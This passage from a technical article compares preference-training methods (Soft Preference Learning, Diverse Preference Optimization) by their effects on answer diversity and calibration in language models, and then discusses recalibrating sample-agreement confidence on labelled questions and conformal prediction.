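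In the earlier example, the base model and people's preferences both favour one answer 60% of the time on one question and 80% of the time on another. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimum of ordinary preference training gives those answers 98.9% and almost 100%. With $\alpha=1$, the optimal shares would be 61.0% and 82.1%, close to the base model's. With $\alpha=0.2$, they would be 90.3% and 99.95%, so the model would still be overconfident by about 25 points on average.

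Slocum and colleagues found that values between these extremes worked best, because quality falls when $\alpha$ is high. They trained Mistral 7B Instruct on human preferences and sampled 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO at various token temperatures, for all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. With 128 attempts at the hardest GSM8K maths problems, it also beat standard DPO by 10% and DPO at a higher temperature by 4%. On easier problems, standard DPO did best.

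They tested calibration but not agreement across samples. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, they used the probabilities of the letters A to D as confidence in multiple-choice answers. The DPO model was worse calibrated than the SFT model it started from. As they raised the global temperature, calibration error soon fell below the SFT model's, and accuracy stayed about the same.

For a one-letter answer, agreement at temperature 1 estimates the probability of the top letter, so the result is relevant. But adjusting the token temperature can also correct overconfidence on a single letter, without retraining. The method's advantage should lie in longer answers, for which calibration was not tested. Better calibration also doesn't show that the scores rank right answers above wrong ones more reliably.

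Diverse Preference Optimization instead changes which pairs of answers the model learns from. Ordinary DPO often pairs the best answer with the worst. Lanchantin and colleagues sample a pool of answers, score them with a reward model, and form high-reward and low-reward groups. They train the model to prefer the most unusual answer in the high-reward group to the most common answer in the low-reward group. An answer counts as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if its words are rare in the pool, or if another language model rates it as unusual.

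The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent people with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. Both DPO and the new method used fresh answers generated during training. In 10,000 outputs per model, the average share of distinct values was 24% for the original model, 9% after DPO and 54% after the new method. A reward model rated the quality of all three about equally. In another task, the models listed five words for a story with a given title. One setting of the new method made the lists 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, with 6.4% lower quality.

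These tasks have no right answer, so they provide no evidence about calibration. The method's aim could even harm calibration on factual questions, because Lanchantin and colleagues want answers with equal rewards to have equal probabilities. Suppose the reward model can't tell 1912 from 1913 and scores them equally. A base model that gives 1912 in 80% of its replies to one question, and the right answer in 60% of its replies to another, would move towards an even split on both. The replies would vary again, but agreement would no longer distinguish the two questions. Soft Preference Learning avoids this in theory, because flattening a distribution over whole replies preserves the order of the probabilities.

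As far as Liu's March 2026 paper indicates, no one has published a test of how either method affects repeated factual answers. Liu leaves measuring the single-cluster rate of models trained with each method to future work.

### Recalibrating after each fine-tune

A developer can also recalibrate the agreement scores on questions with known answers, without changing the model, as Steyvers and colleagues did to set their training targets. If a model's samples agree unanimously on 80 questions and 66 of those answers are right, the developer assigns unanimous agreement a confidence of about 83%. The developer has to repeat this after each fine-tune, because fine-tuning can change how accurate the model is at a given level of agreement.

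The labelled set has to be fairly large. With 100 questions on which all samples agree and an accuracy of around 80%, the standard error of the estimate is 4 percentage points, and halving it takes 400 such questions. The questions should also resemble the ones users ask.

All 80 unanimous answers get the same 83% confidence, including the 14 that are wrong, so a user still can't tell which answers to check.

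Liu makes the same point about conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labelled examples to guarantee a limit on errors. Suppose a developer wants to accept unanimous answers only if fewer than 10% are wrong. In this example 17.5% are wrong, and the developer can't use agreement to pick a safer subset. The developer has to reject all 80, including the 66 right ones.

Developers can also use the same labelled questions to estimate accuracy from agreement combined with a signal that still varies, such as token probability or a verifier's score. Unanimous answers can then get different confidences. To limit computation, Liu proposes running the least demanding check first and continuing only if the result is inconclusive, and reports that 57% of queries stopped after the first check, token entropy. On factual questions, token entropy is only slightly better than guessing, so an answer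 that passes this check may still need a verifier.
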